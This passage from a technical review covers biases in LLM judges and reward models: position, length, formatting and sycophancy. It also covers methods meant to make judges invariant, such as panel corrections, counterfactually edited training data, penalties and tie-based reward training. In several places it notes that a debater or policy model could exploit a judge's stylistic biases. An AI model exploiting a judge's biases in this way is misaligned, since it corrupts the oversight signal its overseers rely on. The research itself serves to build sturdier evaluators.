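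Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same 419 pairs to eight judges to separate the effect of the judge from that of the edit. Reversing the order of a pair changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The MiniMax models also showed less bias towards answers padded with meaningless text (about 13%, compared with 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B). Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.957).

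Li and colleagues had Claude instead of GPT-4o write the flawed answers. The same judges then scored up to 40 points lower, even though the flaws had the same subtlety ratings. But the judges stayed in nearly the same order on four of the five comparable measures.

Both explanations therefore have good evidence. The choice of editor strongly affects the absolute rates, but the ranking of the judges is more stable. An auditor can use a shared set of pairs to choose between judges, but a flip rate from one set may not hold on another. Only 37.7% of pairs changed as they should, but this result remains ambiguous because both the editor and the judge were small models. Running a stronger judge on the same 493 pairs would help settle it.

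The audits also differ on whether more structured reasoning helps. In *Judging the Judges*, reasoning step by step reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. When a scoring rubric was added to the step-by-step reasoning, Claude's preference rose to 0.73. Tapwal and colleagues also found more bias when judges had to consider a list of criteria. Perhaps criteria such as fluency and clarity lead judges to reward style more, but the two studies used different models and prompts.

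### Why a panel's agreement is not enough

Combining several judges works poorly when they make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took majority votes among repeated samples from Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala prove that ordinary scores may not even reveal which pattern of agreement reflects quality. They model the scores of a panel as

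x = uq + vc,

where x lists the judges' scores for one answer, q is the answer's quality, and c is an irrelevant feature such as length. The vectors u and v say how strongly each judge responds to quality and to the irrelevant feature. They are perpendicular and have length one, and q and c are independent standard normal variables.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 respond only to quality, while judges 3 and 4 respond only to length. In the records, the judges within each pair always agree, and the two pairs are unrelated. The records would look exactly the same if judges 1 and 2 responded only to length and judges 3 and 4 only to quality.

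The general proof uses the fact that a normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix, which here is uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Rotating u and v together within their plane leaves that matrix unchanged. A rotation by 90 degrees swaps the two directions, apart from a sign, so we can't identify u even with unlimited records.

The theorem covers an idealized case in which quality and the irrelevant feature contribute equally to the scores. If one contributed more, an analyst could recover the two directions from the records but still couldn't tell which was quality. That would take an extra assumption, such as that quality matters more, or extra data, such as human labels or edited pairs. If an editor lengthens the answers without changing their quality, only judges 3 and 4 change their scores.

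### How VoirDire uses the changes in scores

VoirDire turns these changes into a correction for the whole panel. Suppose there are two judges, and adding markdown to any answer raises judge 1's score by 2 points and judge 2's by 1. The method has four steps:

1. Score each original and edited answer and take the difference, Δ = x(edited) − x(original). Here Δ is always (2, 1).
2. Average the products ΔΔᵀ over all pairs to get a second-moment matrix, G. Its entries are the average squared change for each judge and the average product of the changes for each pair of judges. Here G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The products don't cancel when changes have opposite signs, and the method doesn't subtract the average change, because a consistent change is itself a bias.
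3. Shrink the scores along the directions that react most to the edits: x̃ = x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G (5 in this example) and α sets the strength, from 0 to 1.
4. Choose the judges' weights w to make Var(wᵀx̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²) as large as possible. The final score is wᵀx̃.

With α = 1, step 3 maps a plain answer's scores of (8, 6) and its markdown version's scores of (10, 7) to the same pair, (−0.8, 1.6). With α = 0.5, it halves the gap between the two versions' scores.

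The numerator in step 4 prevents the panel from becoming a constant judge, because it rewards weights that spread the answers out. The denominator penalizes sensitivity to the edits, and the constant ρ also discourages large weights. In this example, with α = 1, the result is equivalent to doubling judge 2's score and subtracting judge 1's:

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
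| Plain | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Same content, with markdown | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Plain, with better content | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Markdown raises one judge's score by 2 points and the other's by 1. Better content raises both scores by 1 point here, so the combined score can distinguish it from markdown. If better content had raised the scores by the same amounts as markdown, the correction would have removed the improvement too.

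The method also can't correct a bias that none of the edits triggers. The numerator increases with any variation among answers, so if the judges all score confident wording higher and no edit changes the tone, the weights may even favour this bias.

### What VoirDire improved

Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 or 20 open models with at most 14 billion parameters each. They used 32 edited pairs for each type of edit. They mainly compared the method with CARE, which is designed to infer shared biases from the judges' scores alone.

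On the six datasets with numerical scores, VoirDire had a lower average error than every other method. Its error on Yelp reviews was 0.508, which is 26.8% lower than the next-best method's 0.694. On the other five datasets, its error was only 2.5% to 4.9% lower. On the six datasets with two possible verdicts, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 5.3 points, on RewardBench 2. On CivilComments, a version of CARE was more accurate than VoirDire (74.7% against 73.9%).

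The gains are fairly consistent. Making the edited pairs requires no labels, but the researchers used labelled validation data to select the types of edit and to set α and ρ. A developer without trusted verdicts would have to make those choices some other way.

Another experiment measured how much the combined score changed when GPT-4 added rich formatting or references to an answer. The average absolute change was 27.3% smaller with VoirDire than with CARE for formatting, and 18.2% smaller for references. The panel was still not invariant, since formatting changed its score by 0.304 points on average. GPT-4 had also rephrased or expanded some of the answers, so part of the remaining change may be justified.

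Shin and Sala then corrected the panel using other edits, such as numbered sections, icons or invented footnotes, and tested it on the original formatting and references. Corrections based on other formatting edits kept 72% to 81% of the benefit for formatting and 91% to 103% for references. Different cues evidently affect the panel in overlapping ways, much as the directions in *Inside the Unfair Judge* overlapped.

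These percentages measure improvement over a method based on principal components, which was the most sensitive to both kinds of edit. If the scores are comparable across the two experiments, a correction that keeps 72% to 81% of the benefit still lets formatting edits change scores by about 0.49 to 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.506 for averaging the judges' scores. For reference edits, the transferred correction still did better than averaging. An auditor who expects a debater to exploit formatting should therefore include the specific formatting that debater uses among the edits.

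## When training on edited examples helps a classifier and when it harms

A developer who finds that a judge relies on tone can try to correct this by adding edited texts to its training data. Most of the evidence on when this works comes from text classifiers of 2019 to 2022, which were much smaller than today's judges. *COFFEQA* (October 2026) noted that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models had still received limited attention. The older experiments remain useful because they compare edited data with equal amounts of unedited data and led to a theory of when edits should help.

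### Film reviews

The first results came from film reviews that crowd workers revised for Kaushik and colleagues in 2019. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a small neural network called a Bi-LSTM.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
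| 1,700 of each | 81.7% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Training the Bi-LSTM on twice as many original reviews hardly improved its accuracy on revised ones, but adding revised reviews to the training data raised it by 36 points. BERT had less to gain, perhaps because its pretraining had already included far more text in which these shortcuts failed.

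In the original data, "horror" occurs mostly in negative reviews and "romantic" mostly in positive ones, so a linear classifier gives both words a large weight. The editors had no reason to change either word when they turned a negative horror review into a positive one, so "horror" no longer predicted the label in the combined data. Nobody had to identify genre as irrelevant beforehand, whereas the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues require a measurement of each irrelevant attribute.

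The revised test reviews favour classifiers trained on revisions, because both sets of revisions came from the same editing project. On reviews from other sources, the gains were mostly smaller and harder to measure. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words, scored 82.6% on Amazon reviews after training on original and revised reviews, and 66.9% after training on the same total number of originals alone. In a follow-up paper with equal numbers of positive and negative test reviews, the figures were 78.6% and 74.3%, so much of the first gap may have come from the uneven numbers of positive and negative reviews in the earlier test set.

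### Why classifiers use shortcuts

The follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), uses a small linear model to explain these gains. In terms of debates, suppose that a debater's skill adds equally to the strength of its evidence and to its confidence, and that the correct score depends on the evidence alone:

- evidence = skill + noise
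- confidence = skill + noise
- score = evidence + noise

Skill and the noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A judge fitted by least squares then gives the evidence a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0, even though confidence and score are correlated.

This changes if the judge misreads the evidence. With a measurement error of variance 1, the best weights become 0.6 for the evidence and 0.2 for confidence. Confidence now helps because it is correlated with skill, and so with the evidence that the judge misread. As the error grows, the weight on confidence rises towards 0.5 and the weight on the evidence falls towards zero. If the judge measures both the evidence and confidence with an error of variance 1, the best weights are 0.625 for the evidence and 0.125 for confidence.

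Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a text imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measurement error. If so, a judge that represents arguments more accurately should rely less on tone, even without special training. That would fit BERT's smaller losses in the table above, though such a judge might still rely on tone somewhat.

A label-flipping edit changes the evidence but not the confidence. After enough such edits, confidence is no longer correlated with strong evidence, so the best weight on confidence is zero, even for a judge that misreads the evidence. The paper reaches the same conclusion for anti-causal data, where a classifier would use both features even if it measured them perfectly.

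The theory makes a prediction. If the words that editors changed are the ones that determine the label, replacing them with random words in the training data should do the most harm on reviews from another source. Replacing the other words should do less harm there, or even help. The researchers tried this with a linear classifier (an SVM) and with BERT, testing on more film reviews and on Yelp reviews. Accuracy changed by these numbers of points:

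| Words replaced with random ones | SVM, films | SVM, Yelp | BERT, films | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words that editors had changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM's results closely matched the prediction. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp both times, but much less when the edited words stayed in place. The same pattern didn't appear for words picked out automatically by a network's attention or gradients.

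The researchers also tried programs from 2017 to 2020 that automatically rewrote positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. An SVM trained with the best of these rewrites scored 74.3% on Amazon reviews, compared with 79.3% when trained with human revisions and 74.5% with more original reviews. Language models are much better editors now. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that adding edits written by language models generally made classifiers more robust on human-written edits of SIB200, a multilingual dataset.

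### Edited examples or more examples

Editing costs money that could buy new examples instead. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made this comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They used the sentence pairs that Kaushik's workers had edited, which came from a dataset called SNLI, and trained RoBERTa on three sets:

| Training set | Pairs | Different four-word sequences |
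|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,700 | 21,500 |
| Originals and their edits | 8,300 | 42,500 |
| Unedited SNLI pairs | 8,300 | 60,200 |

On MNLI, which covers the same task with text from more varied sources, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on an equal number of unedited pairs. This may be because a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, so the edited set contains about 30% fewer distinct four-word sequences than the unedited set of the same size. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying crowd workers to edit training data this way if editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, but they still recommend edited examples for testing.

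This conflicts less with the 2019 results than the title suggests. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, training BERT on the same 8,300 pairs instead of unedited ones raised its accuracy on edited test pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The edits helped on close variants of known texts but not on ordinary or unfamiliar ones.

A judge that trains debaters needs to handle both kinds of text.

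### When editors change only part of the evidence

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can make a classifier worse. In one of their examples, a lady's two children are eating a pizza, from which it follows that "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns that sentence into a contradiction. Every word except the verb occurs with both labels in this pair, so a simple classifier learns to rely only on the verb. It then misses the contradiction when another editor changes "two" to "three".

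Their mathematical version has a label y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability and two groups of features. The robust features x_r always relate to the label in the same way, while the relation of the spurious features x_s can change on new data:

x_r = yμ_r + noise and x_s = yμ_s + noise.

Each noise term has a variance of 1 once the label is known, and the vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. Writing x for all the features together and μ for (μ_r, μ_s), the covariance matrix of x is I + μμᵀ and its covariance with y is μ. Least squares then gives the weights

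w = (I + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²).

The weights depend on what the editors do:

1. Without edits, ‖μ‖² = 2 and the weights are (μ_r/3, μ_s/3). The classifier relies on both groups equally.
2. Suppose editors add a copy of each example in which they flip the label, move all the robust features by −2yμ_r, and leave the spurious ones alone. The spurious features now occur equally with both labels and are uncorrelated with the robust ones. The weights become (μ_r/2, 0), which is the best predictor that ignores the spurious features.
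3. Suppose editors move only some of the robust features, whose part of μ_r is μ₁, with a = ‖μ₁‖². The unedited robust features also occur equally with both labels, so the classifier treats them as spurious. It gives the edited features the weights μ₁/(1 + a) and everything else zero.

Joshi and He define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the best invariant predictor, on new data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Without edits, this error is 1/6. They state that partial edits do worse than this if a is below about 0.767. However, their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. Including it gives an error of

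(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which exceeds 1/6 only if a is below 1/2.

| Share of the robust signal that editors change (a) | Error with edits | Error without edits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 75% | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.167 |

The correction leaves their main point intact, since edits that cover too little of the evidence can still be worse than none.

The threshold also depends on the new data. If the spurious features now predict the wrong label as strongly as they once predicted the right one, the error without edits rises to 7/18, or about 0.39. Partial edits are then worse than none only if a is below 1/8. A developer whose judge will train debaters may face such a reversal, and should therefore accept edits that are less complete than those needed for a judge that will grade ordinary text.

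### Tests across kinds of edit

To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik's edited sentence pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half originals and half edits of one type, and tested it on several types.

| Training data | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on phrase replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
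| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but reduced it on every other kind of edit in the table, including by 14 points on negations. That figure is imprecise because the negation test has only 80 examples. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples of training data, the loss was 9 points. Training on phrase replacements generalized better to other kinds of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others.

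With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers included more kinds of edit. Adding more edits from the same workers helped less. Edited data gave better results than unedited data only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, unedited data did better, presumably because new unedited examples kept adding variety after new edits had stopped doing so.

Stronger models may also gain less from edited examples. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the full edited set, compared with 59.7% after training on unedited data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them.

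Keeping edits to a small share of the training set can limit the harm. In another experiment, only 10% of the 7,000 training examples were edits. Training with insertions then gave 77.3% accuracy on negations, the same as training without edits, and raised accuracy over all kinds of edit from 71.4% to 72.9%. The unedited examples seem to have kept the classifier using the features that the editors neglected.

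### Shortcuts that edits strengthen

Editors' habits can create or strengthen shortcuts. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to make one sentence contradict another. In the original SNLI data, pairs containing a negation word were already more likely to be contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edited data strengthened this association.

They then tested RoBERTa on pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the first. On examples from MNLI, its accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on unedited data. On artificial examples that end in "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the meaning, the figures were 49.6% and 57.5%. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data led to lower accuracy on those artificial examples than even training on the 1,700 originals alone.

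Edited data also strengthened the association between word overlap and the label. Among pairs where the first sentence contained more than 90% of the second's words, the second followed from the first even more often. It isn't clear whether this changed the classifiers' behaviour, because both versions scored below 10% on the test designed to detect reliance on overlap.

A similar problem might arise for a judge of debates if an editor made arguments wrong by deleting their qualifications. Many short, blunt arguments in the training data would then be wrong, and the judge could learn to treat brevity as a sign of error. A developer can look for such patterns before training by checking whether length, negation or any other simple feature predicts the label better in the edited data than in the original.

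### Edits that miss their target

An editor may also change the wrong part of a text. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, work out how often this can happen before edits stop helping. They use beer reviews such as "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific", where the label covers only the smell. A correct edit makes the smell awful, flips the label and leaves the taste unchanged. A mistaken edit flips the label but changes the taste instead, so "smells great" now occurs with a negative smell label.

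They measure each signal by its mutual information with the label, I(X, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let X₁ be the smell text and X₂ the taste text, and suppose that a share α of the edits are mistaken. In the combined data, the probabilities of the label given each signal become

p(Y | X₁) → αp(Y) + (1 − α)p(Y | X₁)

p(Y | X₂) → (1 − α)p(Y) + αp(Y | X₂).

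Correct edits therefore weaken the shortcut, while mistaken edits weaken the signal the classifier should use. By the paper's criterion, editing helps if it removes more information from the shortcut than from the true signal.

Suppose both labels are equally common, the smell text predicts the label with 75% accuracy, and 20% of the edits are mistaken:

| Signal | Bits before editing | Bits after editing | Loss |
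|---|---|---|---|
| Smell text (75% accurate) | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| Taste text, if 75% accurate | 0.189 | 0.007 | 0.181 |
| Taste text, if 60% accurate | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

Editing helps against the strong shortcut but not against the weak one, which carried little information before editing. When the two signals are equally informative, editing helps as long as fewer than half of the edits are mistaken. This criterion may understate the benefit of editing against weak shortcuts, since in the last row the shortcut almost disappears and the smell text keeps most of its information.

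Plyler and colleagues tested the idea without human editors. One network selected the words that seemed to determine the label, and a language model replaced them with words that fitted the opposite label. They then trained a new selector on the original and edited data and measured how many of its chosen words human annotators had also marked. This share rose in six of seven experiments, including from 45% to 62% for the smell of beers and from 26% to 40% for the location of hotels. It fell from 87% to 83% for the appearance of beers in a dataset where the aspects were only weakly correlated, which is where the theory predicts little benefit. The results varied a lot between runs.

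If the new selector makes fewer mistakes, it can guide another round of edits. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) describes a simplified model of this process in which the result depends on whether the first selector's error rate is below a threshold. If it is, and there are enough examples, the error rate falls each round until it reaches the level it would have without the shortcut. If the error rate starts above the threshold, each round strengthens the shortcut and the selector ends up choosing it.

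For the smell of beers, agreement with the annotators rose from 56% to 78% after one round and 94% at the end. For palatability, it rose only from 23% to 38%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across three runs. On restaurant reviews written by a language model, two of three runs settled on the food and the third on a different aspect. Results would vary like this if some runs started on the wrong side of the threshold, though random variation in training could also explain it.

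The theory suggests that a developer shouldn't let a biased judge choose which words to edit. If the judge marks confident phrases as the reason an argument is good, the editor will change the tone, flip the label, and produce data in which tone determines the label.

### Judges that learn one kind of error

The same problem could affect a judge that learns to spot factual errors. Suppose a developer produces wrong arguments for the mountain debate only by changing the mountains' heights. A judge could do well on this data by checking the figures and ignoring everything else. It would then overlook the omission of "above sea level", because qualifications appeared equally often in the right and wrong versions.

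Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, ran a similar test on a modern language model, Qwen3-8B. The model read a claim with supporting evidence and decided whether the claim was true. They made true claims false by altering their numbers in six ways, such as changing "3.5%" to "six percent", inverting a value, or replacing the digits with "#" signs.

| Training data | True claims accepted | Wrong numbers in words rejected | Inverted values rejected | Hidden numbers rejected |
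|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.4% | 69.6% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Original claims only | 95.8% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Originals and inverted values | 93.2% | 29.2% | 98.1% | 17.1% |
| Originals and all six kinds | 93.2% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 100% |

After training with inverted values as the only edits, the model was nearly perfect on those but rejected far fewer wrong numbers in words than it had before any training. The loss came from training on the unedited claims, which by itself made the model accept almost every altered claim. Adding the inverted values undid part of the damage. In Joshi and He's results, by contrast, training on one kind of edit often did worse than training on no edits. In both experiments, though, the model learned much more about the kind of edit it had seen than about the others.

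Training on all six kinds of edit raised average accuracy on altered claims to 97.7%. Aarnes and Setty also left out one kind at a time and tested the model on it. The model still rejected 95.3% of claims with a wrong range of values, but only 62.0% of those with wrong numbers written in words and 13.4% of those with hidden numbers. A developer can run the same check on a judge by leaving one kind of edit out of training and testing on it.

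The model could have gotten its perfect score on hidden numbers without reading the evidence. A claim with "#" signs in place of its number isn't obviously false, but every such claim in the data had the label "false", so the model could have learned to reject any claim containing "#". To avoid this, editors should make wrong arguments right as well as right ones wrong, as Kaushik's workers did with positive and negative reviews. BERT could distinguish their revisions from originals 77.3% of the time, but knowing that a review had been revised didn't reveal its label.

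The same question about variety applies to judges of reasoning steps. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) started from logically verified arguments, inserted one error at a chosen step, and recomputed the later steps so that they followed from it. A Llama-3.1-8B judge trained on these pairs got better at choosing among eight answers to logic problems, raising the average score from 0.528 to 0.591. Its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) for finding errors in mathematical solutions rose from 0.04 to 0.19, which is still very low. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors and may not cover the errors language models make in open-ended reasoning.

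Training on artificial errors can carry over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a language model to insert several types of false statement into scientific peer reviews and trained detectors to find them. The detectors did almost as well on errors inserted by other language models, so they weren't just recognizing the first model's style. In a test on 1,161 real reviews, a detector based on Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 that contained genuine errors of this sort. But it also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a genuine error.

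## Training judges and reward models to be invariant

To train a judge to ignore tone, a developer needs some information beyond ordinary verdicts. The methods that researchers have tried differ mainly in what that information is:

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Penalty | The value of each irrelevant attribute for every training text |
| Edited pairs based on biases | A list of biases, and an editor who can add each one to a text |
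| Edited pairs based on qualities | A list of what makes an answer good, and an editor who can raise or lower each quality |
| Split representation | A measure of the irrelevant attribute, or several raters with different biases |
| Matched prompts | Two versions of each prompt, and a label for whether the difference between them should matter |

VoirDire also needs edited pairs, but it corrects only a panel's combined score and leaves the judges unchanged. The experiments below all use single answers or pairs of answers, so applying their results to judges of debates requires some extrapolation.

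### Penalties for named attributes

Wang and colleagues add an MMD penalty to Bradley-Terry training of a reward model. Their main version, the marginal penalty, enforces f(X) ⟂ Z, so if Z is length, long and short responses should get the same distribution of rewards. They also try a conditional penalty, which they apply separately to chosen and rejected responses. Human preferences are causal-direction data, so the marginal penalty fits if there is no selection. Even then, it can do harm if something like question difficulty affects both the length and the quality of the answers.

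They tested both penalties on four biases, each time using the reward model to train Llama-3 8B by reinforcement learning. Neither penalty was always better, and where the labels came from may explain why.

In the sycophancy experiment, each prompt contained a question and a user's tentative answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the correct response in 80% of the training pairs and in front of the wrong one in the other 20%. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

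The correctness of a response determined whether it got the phrase, so these data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one. Despite its name, the experiment is a limited test of flattery, because the user's tentative answer was always correct, which made the phrase true.

The order reversed when the labels were real human preferences. On a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. This is what the theory predicts, though the differences are small. On questions that only implied a person's gender, the conditional penalty did worse than no penalty (0.264 against 0.181).

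A penalty can also make a model less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers filtered film reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as the music, and then trained models to classify the reviews. The table averages the results for three topics:

| Reward model | Accuracy on reviews that mention the topic | Size of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.2 |
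| Marginal penalty | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias, but the resulting classifier was not much better than random guessing, which is also unbiased. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy from 59–79% to at least 94%. A penalty can evidently greatly improve accuracy when the model would otherwise rely on a shortcut.

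To test for length bias, the researchers had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. Models trained with a stronger penalty ranked shorter responses higher. This shows a weaker preference for length, but a developer would still have to check that the model hadn't started to favor short responses.

The penalty also does nothing about tricks that nobody thought to measure, such as impersonating the judge.

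### Edited pairs based on a list of biases

In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned preference models on edited pairs that targeted a few biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve biases, including length, confident wording, citations, attractive formatting, flattery and position. It also introduces a test set, JudgeBiasBench.

The test starts from pairs of responses where people preferred one. For most of the biases, a language model removes the relevant feature from the preferred response and adds it to the other, so a judge biased toward confident wording, for example, will tend to choose the wrong response. A stronger model then discards pairs where its choice no longer matches the original human preference, leaving 4,504 pairs.

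The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Among 18 judges, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. All of these judges predate the best models of late 2026.

This measure differs from a flip rate because it ignores verdicts that were wrong to begin with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so 15.0% of its verdicts changed. Since most of the edits should only have made the task harder, the 291 improvements suggest that chance or side effects of the rewriting caused many of the changes in both directions.

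To train judges, the researchers had GPT-4o write extra bad responses to each training question that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed one of the biases. They left the good response unchanged. GPT-4o then checked whether the good response was still better, and the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check were removed.

Judges that write out their reasoning learned by reinforcement learning, with one point for each correct verdict. Judges that give scores learned to rank the good response above all the bad ones at once, by minimizing

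−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ),

where s⁺ is the good response's score, the sum covers all the responses to the question, and τ is a constant. The new responses mattered much more than this choice of loss. Adding them to training with an ordinary pairwise loss had already reduced the bias sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, and the new loss brought it down to 12.2%.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
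|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | with biased responses | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | with biased responses | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | with biased responses | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

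The high accuracy on edited pairs, which the paper treats as robustness, may be a sign of a new bias. An invariant judge would be equally accurate on the original and edited pairs, but all three of these judges are more accurate on the edited ones. The edits probably didn't make the better response easier to recognize on its merits, since judges with ordinary training did much worse on the edited pairs. More likely, the trained judges have learned that a very confident or heavily formatted response is usually the wrong one, because it always was in the examples GPT-4o wrote for them.

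Such a judge still depends on presentation, and a debater could exploit it by writing plainly. The test set would mostly miss this because the feature usually appears in the worse response. The remedy is to add each feature to good and bad responses equally often, in both training and testing.

Training on the biased responses also lowered some scores on other benchmarks. The reasoning judge's score fell from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. The scoring judges lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench but gained 1.5 and 2.8 on RM-Bench. The loss grew with the amount of biased data. When the reasoning judge was trained on as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, its score on a third benchmark, RMB, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

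The researchers tested the judges only on the kinds of bias covered in training, and they did not use the judges to train another model or select its outputs. Their results therefore don't show whether the judges are robust to other biases or would stay robust when another model's outputs are optimized against their scores.

### Edited pairs based on a list of qualities

Listing every bias in advance is hard. In 2024, RRM avoided the need for a list by adding comparisons with responses written for other prompts, so that a polished style was not enough to win. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* develops this idea into a method called Crome, which requires a list of the qualities that should matter, rather than a list of biases.

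Its causal graph divides an answer A to a question Q into causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting. The two groups may affect each other, but only the causal attributes and the question have arrows to the true reward:

R* = f*(Q, C(A)), so R* ⟂ SP(A) given Q and C(A).

The paper assumes that this relation would stay the same with other raters or writers, while correlations involving the spurious attributes might change. It also assumes that the causal attributes are few enough to list.

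The training data come from four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter.
2. The model rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. An upgraded answer should beat the original, and the original should beat a degraded one.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
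4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

In the mountain example, a degraded answer might still name Chimborazo but give a false reason. If the question is replaced with one about keeping bread fresh, the original and degraded answers are equally useless, however long or confident they are.

The reward model then minimizes

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

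where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The first sum covers the pairs with a better answer, with Δ taken as the better answer's reward minus the other's. The second sum covers the ties, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Each tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the two rewards are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points, so training pushes the rewards of tied answers together.

The model shouldn't learn to use Gemini's editing style as a shortcut, because Gemini's edited answers win in the upgraded pairs and lose in the degraded ones. The ties also cover features that change along with quality. If a clearer answer is also longer, the upgraded pairs alone could train the model to score longer answers higher. Showing the same pair as a tie under an unrelated question counteracts this.

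But a reward model could score the answers in every tied pair equally without being invariant. It could learn to recognize off-topic answers, give them all the same low reward, and continue to reward length in on-topic answers. Only experiments can show how much training on ties reduces the reward for length in on-topic answers.

The researchers compared several kinds of tie, and all of them made the reward model more robust than training on upgraded and degraded answers alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On reWordBench, which applies changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its original style. This fits the worry about off-topic answers, since these ties teach the model to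 ignore style in answers to the actual question. However, the rewritten content never matches perfectly.

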